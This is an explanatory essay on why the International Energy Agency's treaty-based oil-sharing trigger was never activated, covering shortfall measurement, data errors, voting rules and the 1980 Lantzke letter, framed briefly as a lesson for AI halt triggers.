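# Why the IEA's emergency oil-sharing trigger was never activated, and what this implies for AI halt triggers

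## The 1974 oil-sharing agreement and what it was for

Sixteen oil-consuming countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, after Arab producers had cut their oil output and the price had roughly quadrupled. Its founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program (IEP Agreement), contains a rule for another such crisis. If the members as a group lose 7 percent of their oil supply, or can reasonably be expected to, each must cut consumption and together they must share the remaining oil. The drafters wanted these measures to take effect without governments first having to agree on them during the crisis.

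The members have never activated the rule, despite several oil crises in more than fifty years. They have instead managed shortages informally or agreed case by case to sell oil from their emergency stocks. This record is relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals for controlling it also rely on a trigger. An AI halt trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that is meant to stop or pause the training or deployment of AI systems when it is met. The oil trigger went unused even though it had a binding treaty behind it and a permanent staff to operate it.

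### The embargo from the buyers' side

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, a group of Arab oil exporters began to cut production from about 20.8 million barrels per day (mb/d) to about 15.8 mb/d, and announced further cuts every month until their demands were met. Saudi Arabia and Libya stopped nearly all deliveries to the United States. The exporters also targeted Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa, but planned to keep supplying the usual amounts to countries they regarded as friendly. The reference price of a barrel rose from $2.59 to $11.65 on 1 January 1974. These figures come from the IEA's *History of the International Energy Agency* (1994) by Richard Scott, who was the agency's chief lawyer for most of its first twenty years. It is a well-documented insider's account that is favourable to the agency.

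Because the exporters chose which customers to supply, the consuming countries had different interests. A government on the friendly list had little to gain from a common front and risked offending the exporters by joining one. Each government was tempted to protect its own supply, and buyers who feared running short had good reason to outbid one another for whatever oil was available. Some prices rose as much as sixfold on the spot market, where cargoes sell one at a time outside long-term contracts.

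The oil companies carried out what sharing there was. They spread the available oil across their affiliates and customers roughly in proportion to actual or forecast consumption. They had poor information and took some political risk, since the governments of both producing and consuming countries could hold the result against them. Scott remarks that governments would normally have made these decisions, but they were not equipped to do so in 1973.

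### Why the existing plan stayed on the shelf

The industrial countries did have an oil-sharing plan under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), their economic organisation in Paris, but the plan covered only the European members. Ships and aircraft on international routes would get their fuel in full. Members would receive 90 percent of the remaining oil in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would distribute the other 10 percent to relieve serious hardship.

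But the formula took effect only if the OECD Council voted unanimously to start it. A member could abstain without blocking the others, but the decision would not have applied to that member, so an abstainer with spare oil would have kept it. According to the IEA history, nobody officially proposed using the plan because everybody expected the vote to fail. A panel of fifteen oil companies that was supposed to advise on how much oil was available also did not meet, because it lacked the same unanimous approval. The Council issued only recommendations, on fuel for shipping, fishing and civil aircraft. Under a separate, non-binding recommendation, European members were to hold stocks equal to 90 days of consumption, but they held about 70 days' worth when the crisis came.

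In a 1975 article that Scott quotes, Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's executive director in its early years, gave reasons beyond the unanimity rule for the plan's failure. Governments trusted the market to sort itself out, he wrote, and some were reluctant to offend the exporters, but lack of information was "the really decisive element". If he was right, a different voting rule would have solved only part of the problem, since ministers who do not know how much oil is missing will hesitate under any procedure. Better figures alone would hardly have been enough either, because they would have shown the better-supplied countries exactly how much they stood to give up. The IEA's founders seem to have blamed both the voting rule and the lack of information, because they wrote a trigger into the treaty and also required members to supply data.

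### Moving the vote

The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a joint body of oil-consuming countries in December 1973, while the embargo was still on. Thirteen governments met in Washington the following February, where the United States offered to put part of its own petroleum into a common pool in an emergency and suggested a sharing formula and criteria for deciding when a shortage existed. France did not accept the conference's conclusions and stayed out of the negotiations that followed in Brussels. It abstained when the OECD Council set up the agency on 15 November 1974, and did not join until the 1990s. The sixteen founding members signed the IEP Agreement on 18 November and began applying it immediately, before their parliaments had ratified it.

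Under the OECD plan, governments had to vote before anything could happen. Under the IEP Agreement, the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff of international civil servants led by an executive director, acts first by making a "finding", a formal determination that the shortage has reached the level in the treaty. The sharing obligations then enter into force, a step known as activation, unless the Governing Board stops them by a large majority. The Board makes the agency's decisions and consists of representatives of the member governments, more often senior officials than ministers. The change meant that governments opposed to sharing, rather than those in favor, had to assemble the votes.

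Scott lists this among the main lessons governments drew from 1973. They wanted the decision to start sharing to be a technical one, made by people no single government could pressure, with a political safeguard at the end. The second volume of the IEA history uses the phrase "without a prior political decision", which is a narrower claim than full automaticity. Scott writes that the system is not fully self-executing, because somebody has to make the finding and the Board can overrule it.

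The founders chose a treaty because of the same distrust of governments under pressure. Sharing is a burden for whichever country has more oil than its neighbours at the time, and producers might threaten that country in particular. Scott argues that no government would accept this burden unless it was confident that the others would do the same when their turn came. The unmet stock recommendation had shown that governments might not keep a non-binding promise. A treaty would also help a government at home, because it could tell voters that it was bound to send oil abroad.

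### The insurance policy

Étienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who chaired most of the Brussels negotiations and became the Governing Board's first chairman, explained the scheme to the public soon after the signing, in an article that the IEA history reproduces. He wrote that the members had meant to take out "a sort of insurance policy against supply difficulties which might occur". The scheme rested on equal sacrifice, with every participant making a comparable effort. Davignon added that the precision of the sharing rules did not make them the essence of the programme, which also covered relations with oil companies and producers and a long-term effort to use less imported oil.

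The comparison is good, within limits. The agreement was a form of mutual insurance, in which the policyholders are also the insurers. The yearly premium is the cost of keeping oil in storage, the insured event is a loss of supply of a stated size, and the payout is oil that other members would rather have kept. Davignon also noted that governments would control the pooled oil, so the system depended on their political responsibility. Even as its founders described it, the system would deliver oil only if governments carried out the measures the Secretariat had initiated.

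The *Agreement On An International Energy Programme* (1974) has three working parts, which are easiest to understand in the order an importing country would need them.

The agreement first requires each member to hold enough emergency reserves to sustain its consumption for a set number of days with no net oil imports, based on the previous year's daily averages. The treaty initially set this at 60 days and provided for an increase to 90, which the Governing Board phased in by 1980. A country may in principle count spare production capacity or the ability to switch to other fuels, but in practice members have met the requirement with stored oil.

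Demand restraint is the treaty's term for short-term government measures to cut oil consumption, such as fuel rationing, lower speed limits or limits on heating. Every member must have a demand restraint programme ready at all times, and must use it once the group's loss of oil supply reaches the level set in the treaty. Each government chooses its own measures, as long as they save the amount of oil the treaty requires.

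Allocation would move oil from one member country to another. While sharing is in force, each member has a supply right, the amount of oil it is entitled to. This equals what the country may consume after the compulsory cut, minus what it is expected to draw from its own stocks. A member whose production and imports together exceed its supply right must pass on the excess, directly or indirectly, and a member that falls short may claim the difference. An embargo against one country would therefore be much less effective, because the other members would make up part of the loss.

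These rules describe the general trigger, which applies to the group as a whole. The selective trigger applies when a single member loses more than 7 percent of its supply while the others do not. That member absorbs the first 7 percent, and the other members must supply oil to cover the rest.

### What "never activated" means

The duty to hold stocks has applied continuously since the 1970s without needing a trigger. Only the compulsory cut in consumption and the allocation of oil, which Article 12 of the treaty together defines as "the emergency measures", require activation. The members have never activated the sharing system, so neither obligation has ever taken effect, for the group or for any single country. No member has ever had to give up oil, or been entitled to receive it, under the treaty's formula.

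The IEA has used other parts of its emergency system. Its emergency data system is a set of monthly questionnaires in which oil companies and governments report production, trade and stocks for the current month, the two before it and the two ahead. The executive director activated it in 1979, after Iranian exports had nearly stopped, and again on 9 August 1990, a week after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The agency has also rehearsed allocation in tests. Members agreed to restrain demand in 1979 and 1991, outside the treaty's compulsory scheme, and have jointly released emergency stocks on several occasions. The Governing Board agreed these steps case by case, or the executive director took them after consulting governments, and none required a member to give up oil under the allocation formula.

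In 1980 the Governing Board created a centre, with a panel of arbitrators, to arbitrate commercial disputes between buyers and sellers of allocated oil. The centre has jurisdiction only once sharing begins. Sharing had never been activated, so the centre had not heard a case by the time Scott finished the second volume of the IEA history.

Scott states several times that the oil-sharing trigger had not been activated up to early 1995. The evidence for the years since then is indirect but strong. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists all six collective actions since the agency's creation, and describes collective action as a release of stocks that may be accompanied by measures such as demand restraint. It mentions no allocation of oil among members. The latest of the six began in March 2026, in response to the conflict in the Middle East. When diesel reached record prices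 in many markets that autumn, governments agreed on 7 October to speed up the stock release already under way and to give priority to diesel, according to Abnett and Hansen (2026), in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*.

The oil-sharing system has not been activated in fifty years, although its numerical condition was met, at least for individual countries. Scott acknowledges that some members suffered losses of 7 percent, and in 1979 Sweden formally asked for activation and did not get it. Scott also suggests that the system may have deterred producers from another embargo, but concedes that nobody can verify this. The trigger may therefore have been useful, but meeting the numerical condition was not enough to activate the obligations. The founders had not meant it to be enough in every case. By Scott's account, they had only some kinds of shortage in mind, and the treaty lets the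 Governing Board overrule a finding that the condition has been met.

In 1984 the Governing Board adopted the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM), a procedure for agreeing on stock releases and other steps whether or not a shortage reaches 7 percent. In 1995 it adopted a policy that members would normally consider such steps before turning to allocation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1974 | Signing of the IEP Agreement |
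| May 1979 | Swedish request for activation |
| 11 July 1984 | CERM decision |
| 17 January 1991 | Coordinated stock release |
| 22 February 1995 | Decision on emergency response policy |
| 2005 | Coordinated stock release |
| 2011 | Coordinated stock release |
| 2022 | Coordinated stock release |
| 2022 | Coordinated stock release |
| 11 March 2026 | Coordinated stock release (announced) |

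## How a 7 percent shortfall is measured

The IEA's treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (as amended to February 2018), sets three thresholds in Articles 13, 14 and 17. Two apply to the members as a group and one to a single member. Each compares a loss of oil supply with average daily consumption over a recent year, the "base period".

| Article | Who loses oil | Size of the loss | Consequence |
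|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The group | At least 7 percent | Every member cuts consumption by 7 percent, and members share the available oil |
| 14 | The group | At least 12 percent | Every member cuts consumption by 10 percent, and members share the available oil |
| 17 | One member | More than 7 percent | The other members supply the part of the loss above 7 percent |

The 12 percent threshold moves some of the burden from reserves to consumers. If the group lost 11 percent, members would cut consumption by 7 percent and the treaty's formula would assign the other 4 points to their emergency reserves. At 12 percent the compulsory cut rises to 10 percent, which leaves only 2 points for the reserves.

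Article 17, which covers single members, is stricter than the rules for the group. A group loss of exactly 7 percent is enough, but a single member must lose more than 7 percent of its supply, and the loss must also reduce its consumption by more than 7 percent. Read literally, Article 17 would exclude a member that kept its consumption steady by replacing lost imports from its own stocks. According to the IEA history's summary, the agency's operating manual has a simpler test, which compares the member's reduced supply with its earlier consumption. Article 17 also covers a major region of a country whose oil market is "incompletely integrated", so a region that is cut off can qualify by itself.

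Consumption includes the oil that members produce at home, so imports must fall by much more than 7 percent to cause a 7 percent shortfall. Dieter Kempermann, a senior IEA staff member in the 1970s, gave the example of a group of five countries that produces 40 percent of its oil and imports the rest. If imports fall by 15 percent, the group loses 9 percent of its supply. The countries with no oil of their own lose 15 percent, while a country that needs no imports loses nothing. The example appears in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress.

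With the same proportions, a 10 percent fall in imports would reduce the group's oil supply by 6 percent, too little to activate the general trigger. But every country without its own oil would lose 10 percent of its supply and could invoke the selective trigger, so a moderate shortage could lead to several national claims at once.

### The calculation in three steps

The Secretariat follows a method that the Governing Board adopted in the agency's Emergency Management Manual. It calculates "normal supplies" and "disrupted supplies", then subtracts the second from the first.

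Normal supplies are the average daily consumption over a base period, which Article 18 defines as the most recent four quarters, with a delay of one quarter for data collection. For a crisis beginning in May, the base period would be the previous calendar year. It stays fixed while emergency measures are in force, so a long crisis would not lower the baseline. The data come from monthly statistics that governments submit anyway, and the IEA history describes this step as generally "straightforward".

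Disrupted supplies are the oil that members are receiving, or will receive, during the crisis. The preferred sources for this figure are the emergency questionnaires that the IEA used in 1979 and 1990. Cooperating oil companies fill in Questionnaire A, and each government fills in Questionnaire B, which also covers companies that do not report to the IEA directly. The figures for the two months ahead are estimates that include scheduled shipments.

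At the start of a crisis there may be no questionnaires to use. They are a lot of work for companies and governments, so the executive director has to request them, after consultations. Until they arrive, the Secretariat uses a quarterly supply forecast from the Standing Group on Emergency Questions, a committee of member governments. It then estimates how much oil the world has lost, from what governments, diplomats and the oil industry report, and assumes that the members lose the same proportion of their supply as the world does:

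disrupted supplies = forecast supply of the group × (1 − world loss ÷ forecast world supply)

The shortfall is normal supplies minus disrupted supplies. If it is at least 7 percent of normal supplies, the condition for the general trigger is met. Once sharing has begun, the Secretariat repeats the calculation every month to check whether the emergency continues.

Assuming proportional losses is reasonable when a war or an accident removes oil from the world market, since buyers everywhere then compete for what is left. It is less reasonable for an embargo. If exporters withheld oil only from IEA members, and the members could not replace it elsewhere, the formula would spread the loss over the whole world and understate the members' share. The 1973 embargo was selective, although the oil companies evened out some of its effects. Questionnaires would correct the error, but only after some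 weeks.

### A worked example

Suppose that the members consumed 40 mb/d on average in the base period. Seven percent of this is 2.8 mb/d, so their supply has to fall to 37.2 mb/d to meet the trigger condition. Suppose also that the latest forecast was 40 mb/d for the group and 60 mb/d for the world, and that a war then takes 3 mb/d, or 5 percent, off the world market. The Secretariat would assume that the members have lost 5 percent too, which is 2 mb/d, and the condition would not be met. The world would have to lose 4.2 mb/d for the members' assumed loss to reach 7 percent.

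Suppose that the forecast was 1 mb/d too high, and that members would have received only 39 mb/d even without the war. A 5 percent cut leaves them with 37.05 mb/d. Their true shortfall is 2.95 mb/d, or 7.4 percent, enough for the trigger. But the Secretariat, working from the forecast of 40 mb/d, would still calculate 5 percent and make no finding. If the forecast had instead been 1 mb/d too low, the Secretariat would have calculated 7.4 percent when the true figure was 5 percent, and members would have faced compulsory cuts that the treaty did not call for. In both cases, a forecast error of about 2.5 percent changes whether the Secretariat finds that the trigger has been met.

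Growth in consumption can have a similar effect without any error. If the members' consumption and supply had both risen to 41 mb/d since the base period, the first 1 mb/d of any loss would only return them to the base-period level of 40 mb/d. They would have to lose 3.8 mb/d, more than 9 percent of their current supply, before the calculated shortfall reached 7 percent. In a recession, the trigger becomes more sensitive, because supply is already below the base-period average when the crisis begins.

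Seasonal demand also affects the measurement, because the base period is an annual average and most members use more oil at some times of the year than at others. Article 18 required the Standing Group on Emergency Questions to examine growth, seasonal variation and business cycles, and to report by April 1975. Two decades later the base period was still four quarters long, although according to the IEA history it could be adjusted in appropriate cases.

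### Where judgement enters

All three thresholds apply when a loss has occurred or "can reasonably be expected" to occur. The drafters needed the second condition because cargoes loaded before a war can keep arriving for several weeks after the wells have shut down, and the statistics arrive later still. If the trigger had depended on recorded losses alone, sharing would have begun only once the shortage was well advanced.

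The articles do not specify how likely the loss must be, how soon it must come or how long it must last. Two analysts with the same data could disagree about whether a damaged export terminal will reopen in a week or in six months, and therefore about whether to make a finding.

The IEA history acknowledges that the supply forecast and the estimate of the world loss require judgement, and calls them "reliable but not mechanical elements". The Secretariat also has to consider the cause of the shortage, because a 1980 letter from the executive director excludes some causes. Leaving the judgement to neutral civil servants deals with bias but not with uncertainty. Officials can defend a measurement more easily than a prediction, especially if governments must then restrict consumption and give up oil.

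### What the percentage leaves out

The calculation does not include price. According to GAO, world oil prices rose by 160 percent in the crisis that began with the Iranian revolution, without a shortage of 7 percent or more. A country can therefore suffer most of the economic damage of an oil crisis without meeting the trigger condition.

The agency has kept price out of its later emergency measures as well. In a brochure, the IEA (2013) explains that "prices are not a trigger for a collective response action" because other factors can also cause them to rise. Strong demand, for example, can push up the price when no oil is missing, and rationing would then be the wrong remedy. The drawback is delay, since anyone can see the price of oil within minutes, whereas it takes weeks of reporting to establish how much oil a group of countries is receiving.

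The calculation also misses much of what buyers do when they fear a shortage. According to GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985), the Secretariat concluded after 1979 that panic buying, abnormal stockbuilding and spot-market purchases could drive prices higher than supply and demand justified. It added that prices might not come down again once the disruption was over.

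Stockbuilding is an especially difficult case for the trigger. The treaty counts all crude oil "available to the group" as supply, and a barrel that a company buys and stores seems to qualify even though no consumer receives it. Hoarding could then cause shortages at filling stations without adding to the official shortfall.

The calculation also does not distinguish between fuels. Article 7 defines final consumption as the total for all finished petroleum products, so there can be a severe shortage of one fuel, such as diesel, without a 7 percent shortfall in the total.

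### Errors in the data

In the worked example, an error of 2.5 percent was enough to change the outcome. The errors the IEA found in its own data around 1979 were often larger. GAO reported in its 1981 audit that the monthly submissions from March 1979 to April 1980 consistently overestimated how much oil would be available. The error ranged from 0.3 to 9.5 percent and averaged 4.2 percent. These overestimates made a finding less likely, because at the average error a true shortfall of 7 percent would have looked like about 3 percent.

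A group that the IEA set up in mid-1979 traced the errors to many small causes. Some governments had too few trained staff, or divided the work among agencies with different standards. Some national systems missed imports by industries other than oil. Tankers changed destination mid-voyage, exporters labelled cargoes incorrectly, and oil shipped between member countries could be at sea for weeks after the exporter had recorded it and before the importer had. Companies and governments also closed their books on different dates. The errors did not all go in the same direction. Supply forecasts, especially those of smaller companies, tended to be too low during a shortage.

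In October 1979 the IEA reported that the errors were "too large to allow meaningful reallocations in an emergency". It later described errors of 2 to 3 percent as acceptable for running the system. Errors of that size may be tolerable when dividing up oil once everybody agrees that there is an emergency, but they are a bigger problem for the trigger, because overestimating supply by that much would make a true shortfall of 7 percent look like 4 or 5 percent. GAO considered it an open question whether the system could work with such errors, and suggested that the known data problems might make members reluctant to activate it except in a clearly defined and severe shortage.

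Tests of the system showed similar weaknesses. In a 1980 rehearsal, participants reallocated oil on paper, and some of it was "lost" during the calculations. Even the historical data contained large discrepancies, which the Secretariat had to settle with its own estimates. Staff at a division of the US Department of Energy had serious reservations about whether the system would work in a real emergency, when the data would be newer and therefore worse. Other officials in the department found this too critical. They considered the exercise a success and pointed out that the trade data were more accurate than in earlier tests.

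The IEA responded by recruiting more reporting companies, collecting more information on oil at sea and writing clearer instructions. In the next test, in 1983, the discrepancies came to about 1 percent of the group's supply but reached 5 percent for some members, according to GAO's 1985 report. The shortfall for the general trigger could therefore be measured more reliably than the shortfall for the selective one. An error of 1 percent matters only when the group's shortfall is close to 7 percent, but an error of 5 percent is most of the shortfall needed to meet the threshold. For the selective trigger, the Secretariat also takes its figures from the Questionnaire B of the country that has lost oil, which would benefit from a finding that the trigger had been met.

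Improvement depended on the members' own efforts, which were uneven. The countries that traded the most oil, including the United States, had the largest discrepancies, and the IEA complained that they had not done enough during the 1983 test to resolve the problems it had pointed out. The companies that reported directly also seem to have covered less of the market over time. They accounted for about 80 percent of members' supplies in the 1981 audit and close to two-thirds in the 1985 report. Governments then had to report more of the total, and their coverage of other companies had been one of the weak points.

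The 1985 report also contains the most direct evidence that bad data affected the trigger. During the 1978–79 disruption, the data were so unreliable that the IEA could not determine with confidence whether there was a 7 percent shortage. Elsewhere GAO states without qualification that the shortage did not reach 7 percent. Both statements can be true if the size of the shortage became clear only afterwards, but the IEA needed to know it during the crisis to decide whether to activate the trigger.

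In December 1981 the Governing Board introduced a third form, Questionnaire C, to show how the market was developing before an emergency, including during disruptions too small to activate the trigger. Governments submitted it monthly in normal times, with data for the previous and current months and a forecast for the next. The data proved less useful than the members had hoped, and after attempts to fix the form, the Board abolished it in December 1993.

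Questionnaires A and B did better. The IEA history calls them "quite successful" in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the first real emergency after the reforms. But no government had to give up cargoes based on the figures, so none had the same reason to dispute them.

The IEA still equates normal supplies with consumption in the base period, according to *Energy security data and indicators at the IEA* (Gervais, 2025). The regular monthly statistics arrive about two months late, but an emergency questionnaire provides current figures in a crisis. The IEA now also uses consumption over the latest four quarters to calculate each country's share in a collective action.

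## How a shortfall becomes a binding obligation

A shortfall of 7 percent obliges members to act only after the Secretariat has made a finding. The emergency measures then take effect unless governments block them.

### From the finding to the obligation

Article 19 of the *Agreement On An International Energy Programme* requires the Secretariat to make a finding when a shortage reaches one of the three thresholds. The Secretariat must state how much oil the group and each member stand to lose, and describe the nature of the reduction. It must also ask oil companies for their views and keep the Management Committee informed while it deliberates. The committee consists of senior officials from every member government, so governments will normally know a finding is coming.

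Once the Secretariat has reported its finding, these time limits apply:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Management Committee meets to review the data | 48 hours | 2 |
| The committee reports to the Governing Board | 48 hours | 4 |
| The Board meets | 48 hours | 6 |
| The Board's time to block or change the measures runs out | 48 hours | 8 |
| Members put the measures into effect | 15 days | 23 |

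The time limits add up to 23 days. The IEA history gives 24 days as the worst case, perhaps because it counts the day of the finding. According to the history, members would be highly unlikely to need the full period in an urgent case, and they could in theory begin on the first day if they all agreed.

The committee checks the accuracy of the data and passes on its members' views, but it cannot reject the finding. The Board can stop the measures, activate only some of them or change their start date. If it does none of these things within its 48 hours, even because its members met and could not agree, the activation stands and legally binds every member.

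When a shortage meets more than one of the treaty's thresholds, the Board has to decide on each separately, starting with the 12 percent threshold. In a shortage of 13 percent, it could block the 10 percent cut in consumption and leave the 7 percent cut in place. Governments that wanted no measures would have to win every vote, including one for each member that qualified on its own. Even then, the Board can reverse a blocking decision at any time by an ordinary majority, which is easier to reach than the majority needed to block.

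### Who has to gather the votes

Article 62 gives every member three general votes and additional votes based on its oil consumption, which together make up its combined votes. The Government of Sweden's *Avtal om ett internationellt energiprogram* (1975) reproduces the original treaty, in which the sixteen founders had 148 combined votes. The United States had 51, Japan 18, Germany 11, Italy and the United Kingdom 9 each, and Canada 8. The other ten had between 3 and 5 each.

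To block the general trigger, governments needed both 60 percent of the combined votes (89 of 148) and 36 general votes (12 of the 16 countries). The 60 percent threshold protected the large consumers from a coalition of small countries, and the 12-country minimum gave small countries similar protection from the large consumers.

The five countries with the most votes had 98 combined votes, or 66 percent, but they could not have stopped sharing without the support of seven more countries. Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland could have kept a finding in force against the eleven other members with only 18 combined votes, or 12 percent.

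The selective trigger, for a single member, is even harder to block. Opponents need 42 general votes, or 14 of the 16 countries, and consumption does not affect the count. Any three countries could therefore uphold a finding. Article 62 does not bar the country that has lost oil from voting, so it would need only two allies. The founders presumably made blocking harder here because all the other members would have to give up oil, and so would have a reason to vote against the finding.

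The numbers have changed as the agency has grown. The Saeima's *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu* (2024), the law by which the Latvian parliament approved the treaty, contains the February 2022 version, which lists thirty members and 190 combined votes.

| Decision by the Governing Board | Votes needed in 1974 | Votes needed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Block the general trigger | 89 combined votes and 12 of 16 countries | 114 combined votes and 23 of 30 countries |
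| Block the selective trigger | 14 of 16 countries | 27 of 30 countries |
| Make a finding itself | 89 combined votes and half of the general votes cast | 114 combined votes and half of the general votes cast |

The required shares are almost the same as in 1974, but the United States' share of the combined votes has fallen from 34 to 24 percent. In 1974 the United States and the United Kingdom together had enough combined votes to prevent the others from blocking the general trigger. Under the 2022 table, the United States, Japan and Germany together would be five votes short of being able to do so.

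A government that abstains adds nothing to the blocking total, so abstention works in favour of sharing. This could have helped governments afraid of offending the exporters, because they could let the finding take effect without voting for it. But unlike the OECD plan, the treaty would still have bound them.

The agency's lawyers were proud of this arrangement. Scott's *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, an article based on a 1980 speech, described a "more or less automatic system" that worked without political decisions or vetoes. That fairly describes what follows a finding.

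### When the Secretariat makes no finding

The treaty sets no deadline for the Secretariat's deliberations. If the Secretariat concludes that the conditions are not met, or takes a long time to decide, the Board has nothing to block and the measures do not start.

Article 21 gives members a way around this. Any member may ask for a finding, and the Secretariat then has 72 hours to make one. If it does not, the member can require the Management Committee to meet within 48 hours and report to the Board within another 48. The Board must meet within 48 hours of receiving the report, at most nine days after the original request if the member acts at once. It can then make the finding itself by an ordinary majority. Unlike Article 19, Article 21 sets no deadline for the Board to decide once it has met, or for members to carry out the measures.

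Without a finding by the Secretariat, supporters of sharing need an ordinary majority, which is 60 percent of all combined votes and half of the general votes cast. This is less than the majority needed to block sharing after a finding. Suppose that in 1974 the United States and the United Kingdom had opposed sharing and the fourteen other members had favoured it. With a finding, oil would have been shared because the two opponents would have been ten countries short of blocking it. Without one, sharing would have failed because the fourteen supporters would have had only 88 of the 89 combined votes they needed.

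The difference was even greater when only one member was short of oil. With a finding from the Secretariat, that member needed two allies of any size. Without a finding, it needed 89 combined votes, and the members other than the United States had only 97 in total. If the United States opposed the request, losing Italy's support as well would have defeated it. Abstentions would also have counted against it, because the required 60 percent was a share of all combined votes, not just those cast.

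The system therefore depends heavily on the Secretariat. Scott stressed that its staff, about 125 people in 1980, worked independently of their own governments. But they answer to the Governing Board, which appoints the executive director. An executive director could well hesitate to start a costly system against the wishes of several large members, even if those members lacked the votes to stop it. The treaty does much less to ensure that the Secretariat makes a finding than to protect one it has already made.

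Article 22 requires unanimity for emergency measures that the treaty does not provide for. Scott pointed out that members would need unanimous agreement to set up a parallel sharing system for shortages below 7 percent. In smaller crises, governments that wanted binding measures therefore faced much the same voting rule that had paralysed the OECD in 1973. According to the IEA history, the Board could also use Article 22 to shorten the timetable for activation, again if nobody objected.

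### The letter of 2 June 1980

Sweden's 1979 request for activation raised the question of how the Secretariat should decide whether to make a finding. The Governing Board asked for a paper on the procedure, and Ulf Lantzke, the executive director, replied in a letter to the heads of the national delegations on 2 June 1980. The IEA published the letter in the third volume of its history.

Lantzke wrote that the Secretariat had to exercise "an element of judgement", and conceded that the treaty did not contain the criteria for doing so. He took them from the 1974 Brussels talks, where the negotiators had discussed which kinds of shortage the system was for. The Secretariat understood these to be export cuts by producing countries, for economic or political reasons, and interruptions of production or transport by war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. The system was not meant for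 fluctuations caused by market forces, ordinary operating difficulties in the oil industry, or strikes.

Lantzke also wrote that the Secretariat should not activate the allocation system when it foresaw "an early resumption of sufficient supply". The system's second test had shown that allocation could take about three months to give every member the right amount of oil. If the system shut down before then, some countries could be left with oil they did not want, and everyone's start-up costs would be wasted. Lantzke's letter sets no minimum duration for a shortage, but his argument suggests about three months.

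One part of the letter helped members that wanted a finding. Lantzke concluded that when the Secretariat decided the conditions were not satisfied, it had to tell the Management Committee. A member would then know it was time to consider Article 21.

The IEA history interprets the letter as a clarification of what the founders had always intended, though it acknowledges that the judgements involved make the trigger somewhat less automatic. There are good reasons to accept this interpretation. Lantzke was writing to the representatives of governments, most of which had taken part in the negotiations less than six years earlier, and they could have contradicted him. The only disagreement he mentions concerned how long a shortage had to last. The exclusions are also sensible, since few governments would want to ration petrol across the industrial world because of a two-week dock strike. The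 Board later accepted the letter. The 1994 edition of its emergency manual instructs the Secretariat to follow it, and a 1995 policy decision repeats the exception for short disruptions.

The other reading is that the letter narrowed the trigger after the event. Articles 13, 14 and 17 specify the size of the loss but don't mention its cause. Article 19 requires the Secretariat to report on the nature of the reduction, but only for governments to consider once there is a finding. A formal amendment would have needed a unanimous vote of the Board. Lantzke set out the criteria only after a member had tried to use the system.

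His textual argument is weak. The treaty applies when members "sustain" a reduction in supply, and Lantzke took this to mean that they endure it for a prolonged period. But people can also sustain a loss or an injury in a moment. The French and German versions, which are equally authentic, use "subit" and "erleidet", both of which simply mean "suffers". A footnote in the letter includes these translations and one delegation's view that Lantzke's was "not the only possible interpretation". The footnote's argument for his reading is that it is the most workable, which is a practical reason rather than a linguistic one.

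A 1975 Governing Board document contained a presumption that a disruption would last indefinitely, and the Board did not withdraw it until October 1994. It may have been only a planning assumption. If it also applied to findings, the letter reversed it, because the Secretariat now had to ask whether a shortage would end soon instead of assuming that it would continue.

The second reading better describes the letter's effect, though Lantzke may well have been right about what the negotiators discussed in Brussels. Under the treaty's text, a government had to show only that it had lost enough oil, or soon would. After 1980, the loss also had to have the right cause and be likely to last.

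These extra tests are harder to apply than the percentage. A production cut by an exporter trying to raise the price counts as a cause, but a fall in supply due to market forces does not, and the two can look alike from outside. A strike by oil workers during a revolution could be an ordinary strike or a political interruption of exports. No one can know in the first week of a war whether it will stop exports for three months. These are largely political judgements, although the founders had wanted a technical decision. In each doubtful case the Secretariat could justify waiting, and under Article 19 the system stays off while it waits.

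### Ending and enforcing the measures

Deactivation follows the same pattern as activation. Under Article 23, the Secretariat makes a finding when the shortage has fallen below the threshold or can reasonably be expected to. The measures then end within nine days unless the Board decides, by the same large majority needed to block activation, to keep some or all of them. Without such a finding, Article 24 allows the Board to end the measures itself, but only by that majority. Governments that missed their 48 hours to block the general trigger would therefore have found it no easier to end the measures later.

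In a very long crisis the default changes, and further measures need the Board's approval. Once members have used, or can be expected to use, half of the reserves the treaty obliges them to hold, the Secretariat must make another finding, under Article 20. The Board then has to agree on further measures, such as a deeper cut in consumption, by the same large majority of votes and countries that it needs to block the general trigger at the start of a crisis, so a minority can prevent them.

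The treaty contains no formal penalties for a member that ignores its obligations. According to the IEA history, the negotiators did not contemplate any, and words such as "enforcement" and "sanction" do not appear in the text. The one built-in disadvantage for such a member comes from the formula for supply rights, which assumes that every member has cut its consumption and kept its reserves as required. A country that has not done so receives no extra oil to make up for it. This puts pressure on countries that are short of oil, but it does little about a country that has more than its share and refuses to pass it on, because that country is not asking for any oil.

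Scott argued that formal sanctions would probably be "unnecessary and meaningless", because a member that broke the rules would risk destroying a system that protected it too. Regular reviews and meetings would also expose any country that failed to perform. Ministers seem to have been less sure, because after agreeing on ceilings for oil imports in 1980, they asked for a study of whether the emergency system could penalise countries that exceeded them. Scott's argument is least convincing in a severe crisis, when the oil a government must give up is worth most and voters can see the loss immediately, while the benefit of sharing it depends on a future emergency.

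A government could not have left the agreement quickly, because withdrawal requires twelve months' notice. But at least one government, Sweden, reserved some freedom when it signed in 1974. It declared that membership must not prevent it from taking whatever measures it considered necessary for its traditional policy of neutrality.

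## What members and oil companies would have had to do

As Henderson (1987) notes in *The IEA Oil-Sharing Plan*, the founders had fixed the sharing formula in advance. Governments could therefore work out long before any crisis whether they were more likely to give or receive oil.

### Dividing the shortage

Article 7 of the *Agreement On An International Energy Programme* starts from permitted consumption, which is 93 percent of a country's normal consumption, or 90 percent when the larger compulsory cut applies. If the members' permitted consumption adds up to more than the oil available, their emergency reserves have to fill the gap. Each member's share of the gap is the same as its share of all the reserves that the treaty obliges members to hold:

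supply right = permitted consumption − (member's reserve commitment ÷ group's reserve commitment) × (group's permitted consumption − oil available to the group)

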